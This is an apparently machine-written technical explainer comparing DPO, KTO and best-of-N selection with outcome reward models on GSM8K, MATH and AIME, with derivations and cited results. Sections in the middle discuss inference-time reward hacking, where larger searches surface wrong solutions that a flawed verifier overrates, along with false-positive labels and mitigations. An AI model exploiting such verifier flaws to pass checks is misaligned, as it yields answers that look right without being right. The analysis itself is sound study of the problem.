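# DPO, KTO and best-of-N with an outcome reward model: a comparison on multi-step reasoning

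## What the three methods learn from the same marked solutions

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and best-of-N sampling with an outcome reward model are three ways of getting more correct answers from a language model on multi-step problems. All three can start from the same set of model-generated solutions, each marked right or wrong. DPO and KTO use the marks to retrain the model that generates the solutions. DPO trains on pairs of one right and one wrong solution, while KTO trains on single solutions. Best-of-N uses the marks to train a second model, the outcome reward model, which then picks one solution from several new ones. Most experiments on these methods use mathematics problems because a program can easily check a final number.

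### Solutions, labels and the model that generates them

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training it on worked solutions, or prompting it to reason step by step, leads it to write intermediate results first, and later tokens can then depend on them. A model that has to answer immediately has no written working to build on. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define a multi-step solution as a sequence of steps $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n$ that ends in an extractable final answer $a$. At OpenAI, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a 6-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic. It solved 20.6% of test problems when it wrote out a solution, but 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

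In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The worked solution has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 / 16 = 6 each. A program gives a new solution an outcome label by comparing its final number with 6. This takes no human effort, but it ignores the steps before the final number. A solution that adds the four batches to the two dozen also reaches 6, so it gets the same label as the sound one.

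Cobbe and colleagues call such cases false positives. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the same flaw in their automatic grading. The problem extends beyond arithmetic datasets. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) stress that written steps don't guarantee correct reasoning or a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

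The answer key can be wrong too. When Cobbe and colleagues had contractors re-solve a sample of their problems after an initial round of repairs, 1.7% still produced disagreement. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) later reported label errors in fifteen benchmarks, including theirs, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) identified more questions with ambiguous wording or incorrect keys that an earlier revision had missed. DPO, KTO and an outcome reward model all inherit these errors if they train on the same labels.

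The simplest way to train on marked solutions is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each successive token in a solution. SFT can imitate the right solutions but discards the wrong ones. The three methods here are appealing because they learn from both.

The policy is the model being trained, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it generates solution $y$ to problem $x$. This is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in $y$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy from before this stage of training, usually the model that SFT produced. It is the baseline for measuring how far the policy has moved.

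### One try, eight tries and a vote

Suppose a model generates eight solutions to Beth's problem, and three end in 6. Two others count each batch as one dozen and end in 3. One divides 8 dozen without converting to cookies and ends in 0.5. The last two stop early, one at 8 and the other at 96.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled solution is correct, estimated from this batch as 3/8, or 37.5%. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. If each attempt independently had a 3/8 chance, pass@8 would be 1 − (5/8)⁸, or about 98%. A judge that only picks among the samples can't do better than pass@N, so the gap between pass@1 and pass@N is the most it can add to accuracy.

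Training can move the two measures in opposite directions. Cobbe and colleagues, who call much the same quantities test@1 and test@100, found that test@1 kept improving as they repeated fine-tuning on the same data, while test@100 fell. They think the model grew overconfident and its guesses covered fewer different solutions. Reporting only pass@1 can therefore hide a loss that matters to anyone who plans to sample many solutions and choose one.

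Majority voting picks the most common final answer, without a judge. Here 6 wins with three votes, against two for 3. If four of the five wrong solutions had made the one-dozen mistake, 3 would have won. The method relies on correct reasoning reaching the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested it with 40 samples per problem in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. On grade-school problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. A weaker model with 20 billion parameters improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%, because voting needs a reasonable number of correct solutions.

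Majority voting needs no labels or training, so it is the natural baseline for any trained reward model, and it is hard to beat. Lightman and colleagues found that their large outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting on competition problems. On a set of recent exams, the reward model scored 63.8% overall and majority voting 61.3%, but that lead came entirely from American high-school mathematics contests. Majority voting scored higher in calculus, chemistry and physics, including 80.0% to 68.9% in calculus.

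### From marks to rewards

DPO comes out of work on human preferences, where people compare two answers and say which is better. The usual statistical model of such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden score, or reward, $r(x, y)$ and sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

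where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the rewards counts. Equal rewards give even odds, a lead of one gives about 73%, and a lead of three about 95%.

Right-or-wrong marks fit this model a little awkwardly. When people disagree about which of two summaries is better, the model can use the rate of disagreement to estimate the gap between them. But a right solution beats a wrong one every time, so the gap that best fits the data is infinite, and something other than the data has to limit it.

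The second ingredient is an objective that rewards good answers but charges the policy for drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the standard form:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own solutions. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those solutions and grows as the policy departs from the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is only accurate near the kind of text it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

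The best policy for this objective multiplies each solution's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reward on Beth's problem is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the reference model is right 3/8 of the time. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy is right about 62% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.9%. Two solutions with the same mark keep their relative odds. This preserves some variety among the right solutions, but the probability of the one that added four and two grows by the same factor as that of the sound ones.

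Solving the formula for the reward gives $r$ as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the problem. The log-ratio part is the implicit reward. DPO substitutes this expression for $r$ into the Bradley-Terry model, where the problem-only term cancels between the two solutions in a pair, so DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model. KTO uses the same log-ratio but evaluates each solution individually.

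### The eight solutions under each method

| | DPO | KTO | Best-of-N with an outcome reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right, five wrong | up to 15 pairs | 8 marked examples | 8 labels |
| All eight right, or all eight wrong | no pairs | 8 marked examples | 8 labels |
| What training changes | the solver | the solver | a separate judge |
| Use on a new problem | one solution is enough | one solution is enough | N solutions, of which the judge keeps one |

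The 15 pairs come from matching each of the three right solutions with each of the five wrong ones. They contain no more information than the eight solutions do, since each right solution appears in five pairs and each wrong one in three. Pairing lets DPO contrast solutions to the same problem, raising the probability of one that ends in 6 relative to one that ends in 3. KTO gets three desirable and five undesirable examples and doesn't require pairs, so it could also run on a dataset with a single marked solution per problem.

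An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict a solution's label from the problem and the solution, and its output estimates the chance that the solution is correct. Training the ORM does not change the generator, the model that writes the solutions. Lightman and colleagues use one fixed generator at each model scale so that any difference in the results comes from the reward model.

The methods differ most clearly when all eight solutions have the same mark. DPO then has no pair to form, so the problem drops out of its training set. If a solver gets a problem right 90% of the time, all eight solutions will be right 43% of the time. If it succeeds 5% of the time, all eight will be wrong 66% of the time. At a 50% success rate, all eight marks match less than 1% of the time. DPO therefore learns mainly from problems of moderate difficulty for the solver. Sampling more solutions helps with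 hard problems. With 64 solutions and a 5% success rate, the chance of getting none right is less than 4%.

KTO and the ORM keep their eight labels in these cases, though the labels are probably less useful than eight mixed ones. An ORM could fit eight "wrong" marks by learning that the question is hard, which doesn't help in best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same question. KTO would learn which solutions to make less likely, but with no example of what should replace them. The ORM's advantage also depends on how it is trained. Liu and colleagues describe two common recipes for right-or-wrong data and preferences, one that fits single labels and one that fits pairs with the Bradley-Terry model. An ORM trained on pairs loses the same problems that DPO does.

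Best-of-N selects among solutions at the time of use without changing the solver's parameters. The quality of a single solution therefore stays the same, and the benefit requires generating and judging N solutions for every problem. Best-of-N becomes fine-tuning only when developers train the solver on the selected solutions. Liu and colleagues likewise treat selection at the time of use, the production of training data and reinforcement learning as separate applications of a reward model. A comparison between "DPO" and "a reward model" can mean different things depending on which of these the experimenters ran.

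### The benchmarks and what their scores can show

Most of the evidence comes from four sets of problems. GSM8K, which includes the problem about Beth's cookies, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues commissioned from human writers. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. About 7,500 are for training, and *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) puts the test set at exactly 1,319. Each answer is a single number, and a solution counts as correct if its final number matches the key.

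MATH is a harder dataset of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It has 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Answers may be whole numbers, fractions, matrices or polynomials. Each solution puts its answer in a marked box, and the grader checks for an exact match after standardising notation, so 0.5 matches 1/2. The best language model of the time scored 6.9%. Of six university students who tried 20 of the problems by hand, the weakest got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

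MATH-500 is a by-product of a later experiment. To get more training data, Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 MATH test problems into their training set and evaluated on the remaining 500. Other researchers then adopted those 500 as a test that takes less compute to run.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, with 15 questions per paper and two papers a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so grading is simple and lucky guesses are rare. The typical contestant solves four to six questions.

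These test sizes limit how small a difference between methods the tests can detect. For a model that scores around 50%, the standard error from the choice of problems alone is about 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 9 on one year of AIME. Evaluators often average several runs on AIME, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the error from having so few problems.

Scores from different sources are also hard to compare. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek R1 at 98.3% on MATH-500, while *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI, lists it at 92.2%. Differences in prompts and grading programs probably explain the gap. A gain of two or three points therefore means little unless one team measured both methods in the same way.

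None of the four tests separates the leading models any longer. GPT-4 reached 92% on GSM8K in 2023, a score that the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* treats as effective saturation. On MATH-500, the top five models that Akhtar and colleagues list score between 98.2% and 99.2%, a spread well within the uncertainty they estimate. Vals AI has stopped running MATH-500 on new models, with the top score at 96.4% in January 2026. It has also retired AIME, and its *AIME* (2026) reports that the best model averages 98.1% over the 2024 and 2025 papers. Frontier testing has moved on to questions that no human had answered. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a September 2026 benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, all of them open the month before.

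Smaller models' scores still vary widely on the older tests. On the same Vals AI leaderboard, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scores 44.4%, so a training method could still raise or lower its score considerably. Experiments with DPO, KTO and reward models mostly use models of roughly that class, or older ones, so their results compare the methods on such models and do not show the limits of what AI can do in mathematics.

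## Best-of-N with a trained verifier: OpenAI's GSM8K experiment

Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K together with an early version of best-of-N, and called their outcome reward model a verifier. A 2020 storytelling project had already sampled outputs and ranked them using human preferences, and another team was training a single model to write and rank maths solutions at about the same time. But the OpenAI team varied the parts of the method one by one, so their experiment shows well how an outcome reward model works.

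OpenAI's researchers looked beyond fine-tuning because they estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with about 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, assuming solve rates kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size. That is some 57,000 times the size of their largest model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They attributed this to the models generating solutions from left to right without being able to correct mistakes, so one bad step usually ruins the solution. Recognising a bad solution should be easier than always avoiding writing one.

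### Training the verifier

The generator was a GPT-3 model with either 6 billion or 175 billion parameters. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned it on the human-written solutions for only two epochs (full passes over the data), compared with 20 for the fine-tuning baseline. They stopped early to keep the generator's sampled solutions varied, since a verifier needs variety both in its training data and in the solutions it chooses among. All the models could use a calculator, which prevented many arithmetic errors.

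The generator then produced 100 solutions to each of the roughly 7,500 training problems, sampling at a temperature of 0.7. OpenAI labelled each solution correct or incorrect based on its final number, then trained the verifier for one epoch on the resulting 750,000 or so solutions.

The verifier is itself a language model. It starts as a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3. One special token in its vocabulary serves as an output for the score: the verifier takes the raw value it computes for that token and applies a learned scale and shift. Training minimises the sum of two losses. For a human-written solution $y^*$ and a sampled solution $y$ with label $c$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and leaving out the averaging over tokens, the sum is

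$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log q_\phi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \;+\; \sum_t \big(v_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - c\big)^2.$$

The first part is the ordinary language-modelling loss, where $q_\phi$ is the probability that the verifier gives to the next token. The second is the squared error of the verifier's correctness score $v_\phi$. Both parts exclude the question's tokens. Keeping the language-modelling part improved the verifier throughout, presumably because a verifier that models the text better can score it more accurately.

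Liu and colleagues describe cross-entropy as the common loss for right-or-wrong labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\big[c \log v_\phi + (1-c)\log(1-v_\phi)\big].$$

Cobbe and colleagues tried it and found a negligible difference. This isn't surprising, since both losses are lowest on average when the score equals the true chance of a correct answer. Later teams also trained verifiers with DPO.

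### Scoring every token or the whole solution

The squared error above is computed at every token, so the verifier makes a prediction at each point in the solution. If half of the sampled solutions that open with "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" reach the correct answer to Beth's cookie problem, the target after that line is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest, and the best prediction is 0.5. The score therefore estimates how likely the generator is to finish correctly from that point. All the targets still come from the final answer, whereas a process reward model scores each step separately.

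The alternative is a solution-level verifier, which makes a single prediction after the last token. This task is easier, and the solution-level verifier learned faster at first, but it soon began to overfit. The token-level verifier overtook it and was still improving late in training. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that predicting after every token pushes the verifier to judge the reasoning rather than memorise the correct final answers.

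Part of the token-level verifier's advantage was resistance to overfitting. With 20% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the solution-level verifier reached about the same accuracy as the token-level one. The token-level verifier gained only a little from dropout.

### How much the verifier added

At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues equate this gain with a 30-fold increase in model size, though it required generating and scoring 100 solutions per problem.

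The verifier's gain over fine-tuning depended on the amount of training data. On small training sets there was no gain, probably because the verifier learned the answers to the few problems before learning anything general about sound reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter verifier needed fewer problems than the smaller one to overtake its baseline, though the team ran that configuration only once.

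A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The researchers took this as a sign that the verifier often relies on fairly coarse cues. Their published examples, which they say were slightly cherry-picked, fit that reading. One problem asks how much food a kennel needs for a week if it keeps three German shepherds that eat 5 kg a day each and two bulldogs that eat 3 kg each. The fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model didn't count the dogs properly and answered 49 kg, while the solution chosen by the verifier reached the correct 147 kg. In another problem, Jeff and Brad divide $100, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The solution that the small verifier ranked highest out of 100 candidates gave Jeff $400, which is more than the total.

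### The ceiling on selection

Pass@N, the most that selection can reach, has a simple form when each sample is independently right with probability $p$:

$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $N = 8$ this is 0.983. Only a judge that never overlooks a right solution reaches it.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and putting an average success rate into it overestimates pass@k. If a model solves half of the problems 80% of the time and the other half never, its average is also 0.4, but its pass@8 is about 50%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows the same effect in real data. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 128 MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which would imply a pass@10 of 96% if they were equally hard. The pass@10 calculated from each problem's own success rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

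An imperfect judge lowers the ceiling further. Iyengar considers one that accepts right solutions with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, and then submits an accepted solution at random. Let $a = \tau p$ be the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$ the chance that the judge accepts it at all. The probability of submitting a right answer is

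$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1 - (1-s)^N\big).$$

The bracket is the chance that the judge accepts at least one of the $N$ samples, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of accepted solutions that are right, and it does not depend on $N$. With $p = 0.4$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, eight samples give an accuracy of 74.6%, close to the limit of 75%. On a hard problem with $p = 0.05$, accuracy with the same judge can't exceed 19%, although 100 samples contain a right solution more than 99% of the time.

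*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the general point, mainly with programming tasks, that any judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits the accuracy resampling can reach. Majority voting is also limited. Iyengar reports that the accuracy of voting among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to MATH problems leveled off near 43%, while the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose to 98%.

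### How far best-of-N moves the output

The solutions that best-of-N selects follow a different distribution from the generator's usual output. The KL divergence between the two is at most

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This comes to about 1.84 at $N = 16$, 3.6 at $N = 100$ and 5.0 at $N = 400$.

The derivation is short if no two solutions have the same score and each exact solution is very rare. Describe a solution by its rank $u$, the fraction of the generator's output that scores below it. For a single sample $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ has a rank below $t$ only if all $N$ samples do, which has probability $t^N$, so its density is $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence is then

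$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \ln N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

because $\ln u$ averages $-1/N$ under this density. The density never exceeds $N$, so selection can't make any solution more than $N$ times as likely as before.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound, although researchers had used it for years as the exact value. Their proof assumes independent samples, a different reward for every response and a finite number of possible responses. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the bound exceeds the exact value by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, so it is nearly exact when repeated samples are unlikely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another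 route and extends it to other measures of divergence.

The bound can also be far above the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one right and one wrong. Best-of-N then almost always returns the right one, and the true divergence stays below $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $N$ becomes.

On a task graded right or wrong, suppose the generator solves a problem with probability $p = 0.4$. A policy that always answers correctly, but keeps the generator's relative probabilities among correct solutions, has a KL divergence of only $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$ nats from the generator. Best-of-$N$ with a perfect checker that breaks ties at random never exceeds that divergence. A trained verifier gives nearly every solution a slightly different score, so its choices keep shifting as $N$ grows. The additional divergence comes from the verifier's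 preferences among correct solutions or from its mistakes.

### Why more samples can hurt

In the GSM8K experiment, accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter verifier rose as the number of solutions generated per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues explain that generating more solutions eventually produces wrong ones that the verifier scores highly.

Even rare verifier errors can make best-of-N less accurate when $N$ is large. Suppose 40% of samples are right, and one in a thousand is a wrong solution that the verifier scores above everything else, but its ranking is otherwise perfect. Best-of-N then succeeds when the batch contains at least one right solution and none of the overrated ones, which has probability $0.999^N - 0.599^N$. Accuracy is 97.5% at $N = 8$, peaks at 98.6% around $N = 12$, and falls to 90.5% at $N = 100$ and 67% at $N = 400$. The flaw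 would barely change the verifier's results on a test of randomly chosen solutions, since it affects only 0.1% of them. This is one reason why, as Liu and colleagues warn, a reward model's accuracy at telling good solutions from bad may not predict how well it works in best-of-N.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the selected response either moves in one direction as $N$ grows or changes direction exactly once. The turning point depends on the reward model's errors at the very top of its scale.

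Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put the two effects into one formula. They bound how far best-of-N falls short of some better policy $\pi^*$. Up to constants, and once $N$ is large enough, the shortfall is at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's samples. $C$ measures how rare the better policy's solutions are among those samples, and equals $1/p$ for a policy that is always right. As $N$ increases, the first term shrinks because a good solution is more likely to appear, but the second grows because a larger search turns up more solutions that the reward model scores unreliably.

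They also ran best-of-N with 8,192 solutions per problem from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, scored by four ready-made reward models. The table gives their GSM8K results as the percentage change in accuracy relative to the generator alone. The last column gives results for a more cautious selection rule, which they call inference-time pessimism.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
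| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The quality of the reward model mattered much more than the selection rule. With the weakest reward model, sampling many solutions gave lower accuracy than sampling one. With the two strongest, plain best-of-N still gained over 12%, and the cautious rule had no advantage over it.

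### Ways to limit the damage

Cobbe and colleagues let the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, so that a single overrated solution couldn't decide it. Voting worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive a similar rule from theory. It picks one solution at random from the top $N/M$, with $M$ fixed in advance. Drawing more samples then gives a better estimate of where the top fraction begins, without pushing the selection towards ever more extreme scores. In the calculation above, picking from the top sixteenth would keep accuracy at about 98.4% for any large $N$, because only 1.6% of the solutions in that group are overrated.

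Sriraman and Block also defend ordinary best-of-N, proving that with a well-chosen $N$ it is close to optimal when the goal is to win comparisons against the generator's usual output. For right-or-wrong rewards, winning these comparisons amounts to the same goal as accuracy, and Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for that case. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice wherever the possible drop in accuracy from too many samples doesn't matter.

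The pessimistic rule in the table reduces the influence of high scores. It draws solutions one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so an extreme score makes selection more likely but not certain. The rule has a separate setting for caution, which lets developers increase $N$ without relying more on the reward model.

Khalaf and colleagues favour "soft" best-of-N, which chooses a response at random with weights proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. The reward $r$ has little effect on the choice when $\lambda$ is small, and a very large $\lambda$ reproduces ordinary best-of-N. They also propose drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, and an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best setting from examples with known true rewards. In a synthetic test where the reward model was wrong only on its top 5% of responses,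 a tuned $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with roughly 50 or more samples. Their experiments used small models and preference data, so the size of any benefit in mathematics is unknown. Tuning is easy in mathematics, though, because held-out problems with an answer key supply the true rewards.

Iyengar also argues for measuring the judge's errors on a small labelled pilot before choosing $N$. Across seven benchmarks, a planner that used these measurements came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while each fixed rule he tested lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark. Adding more judges did not reliably help, because about a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, and a majority vote would accept them too.

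### Right answers from bad reasoning

Outcome labels also contain false positives, which are solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. If a type of shortcut often reaches the right number, the verifier learns to reward it. Benchmark scores don't reveal the problem, because the benchmark also checks only the final answer of the solution that best-of-N selects.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured how common such cases are by asking human experts to re-evaluate solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions to be false positives where two attempts were enough to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, 35% where it took three or four attempts, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models given the same task found far fewer false positives. The stronger model's figures were 12%,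 18% and 24%.

Bayes' rule explains the rise. If a fraction $\alpha$ of solutions is truly sound and the checker passes unsound ones at a rate $\epsilon$, the false share among accepted solutions is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, this share is about 5% on problems that the model solves soundly half of the time, and 49% on problems that it solves soundly once in 20 attempts. Sampling 100 solutions per training problem adds solutions labeled "right" for the hardest problems, where the label is therefore least reliable.

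One response is to train a reward model on differences that don't show in the final answer. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Thinking Reward Model on pairs of solutions that both reach the correct answer. They collected reasoning from several open models on 64,000 science and mathematics problems and discarded solutions with wrong answers. They then used DeepSeek-V3.2 to map how the steps in each solution depend on one another, including side branches and points where branches rejoin.

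The same model compared pairs of solutions on effectiveness and efficiency, both in the overall structure and in the individual steps. A solution could lose for an unjustified leap, an arithmetic slip or repeatedly rechecking a settled point. Zhang and colleagues repeated each comparison with the order reversed and kept only consistent verdicts. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the remaining 103,000 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

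On held-out pairs, the new reward model matched the preferred verdict 88.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% and 46.3% for two process reward models. The comparison is biased towards the new model because the same procedure produced both the verdicts and its training data.

The best-of-N result is more informative. Choosing among 16 solutions from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, averaged over five runs, from 44.7% to 64.0%, or about six more problems out of 30. The reward model's training data included no solutions labelled wrong, yet it helped to pick correct ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning leads to better answers. Models may also write longer solutions when they can't solve a problem, in which case a preference for concise solutions would screen out many failures. The baseline is a single solution, and majority voting over the same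 16 might produce some of the gain without any training.

Zhang and colleagues also used the scores in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on rewards for solutions it has just generated. Wrong answers received a reward of 0, and right answers received between 0.8 and 1, depending on the quality of their reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 24.2%, compared with 20.4% when the reward depended only on the final answer.

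## DPO and the falling probability of correct solutions: Llama-2-70B on GSM8K

Unlike best-of-N, DPO uses the labels to change the generator, to make a single solution more likely to be right. Unmodified DPO did poorly on GSM8K, possibly in part because its loss can fall even when the correct solutions in the training data become less likely.

### From the KL-penalised objective to a loss on pairs

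For one problem $x$, both parts of the KL-penalised objective are averages over the policy's own solutions, so they combine into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem of maximising this into one of minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues then define a new distribution,

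$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself.

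Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and in the Bradley-Terry model the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel between a right solution $y_w$ and a wrong solution $y_l$ to the same problem. Putting the policy in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-probability of the observed preference gives the DPO loss for one pair:

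$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big).$$

Here $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability. Computing the loss therefore takes four numbers, the probability of each solution under each of the two models. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for the right and the wrong solution, the gradient of the loss is

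$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[g_w - g_l\big].$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The bracket sets the direction, which is up for the right solution and down for the wrong one. The $\sigma$ factor weights each pair by how badly the implicit rewards order it. This weight is 0.5 at the start, when both rewards are zero, falls to 0.12 once the right solution leads by 2, and rises to 0.88 if the wrong one leads by 2. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly therefore have little further effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model's output could degenerate. The factor $\beta$ scales the update and sets how far the policy must move to build up a lead. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 2 requires a gap of 20 between the two log-ratios.

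### A lower loss with a less likely correct solution

The loss depends only on that gap. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Suppose training with $\beta = 0.1$ moves the log-ratio of the correct solution to −5 and that of the wrong one to −25. The difference in implicit reward is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss drops to 0.127, but the correct solution is $e^5$, or about 148, times less likely than before training. The loss would be the same if the log-ratio of the correct solution had risen by 5 and that of the wrong one had fallen by 15.

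Lowering the wrong solution's log-ratio is also easier than raising the right one's. A probability can't exceed 1, so a log-ratio has an upper limit but no lower limit. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) illustrates this with a reference model that gives the right solution a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.1. The right solution's log-ratio can't rise above 0.92, while the wrong one's can fall indefinitely. Driving the wrong solution's probability towards zero is enough to bring the loss towards zero, wherever the right one's ends up. The slope of the loss with respect to each probability is also proportional to one over that probability. At the start of training, the loss is therefore four times as sensitive to the wrong solution's probability as to the right one's, and the imbalance grows as the wrong solution becomes rarer.

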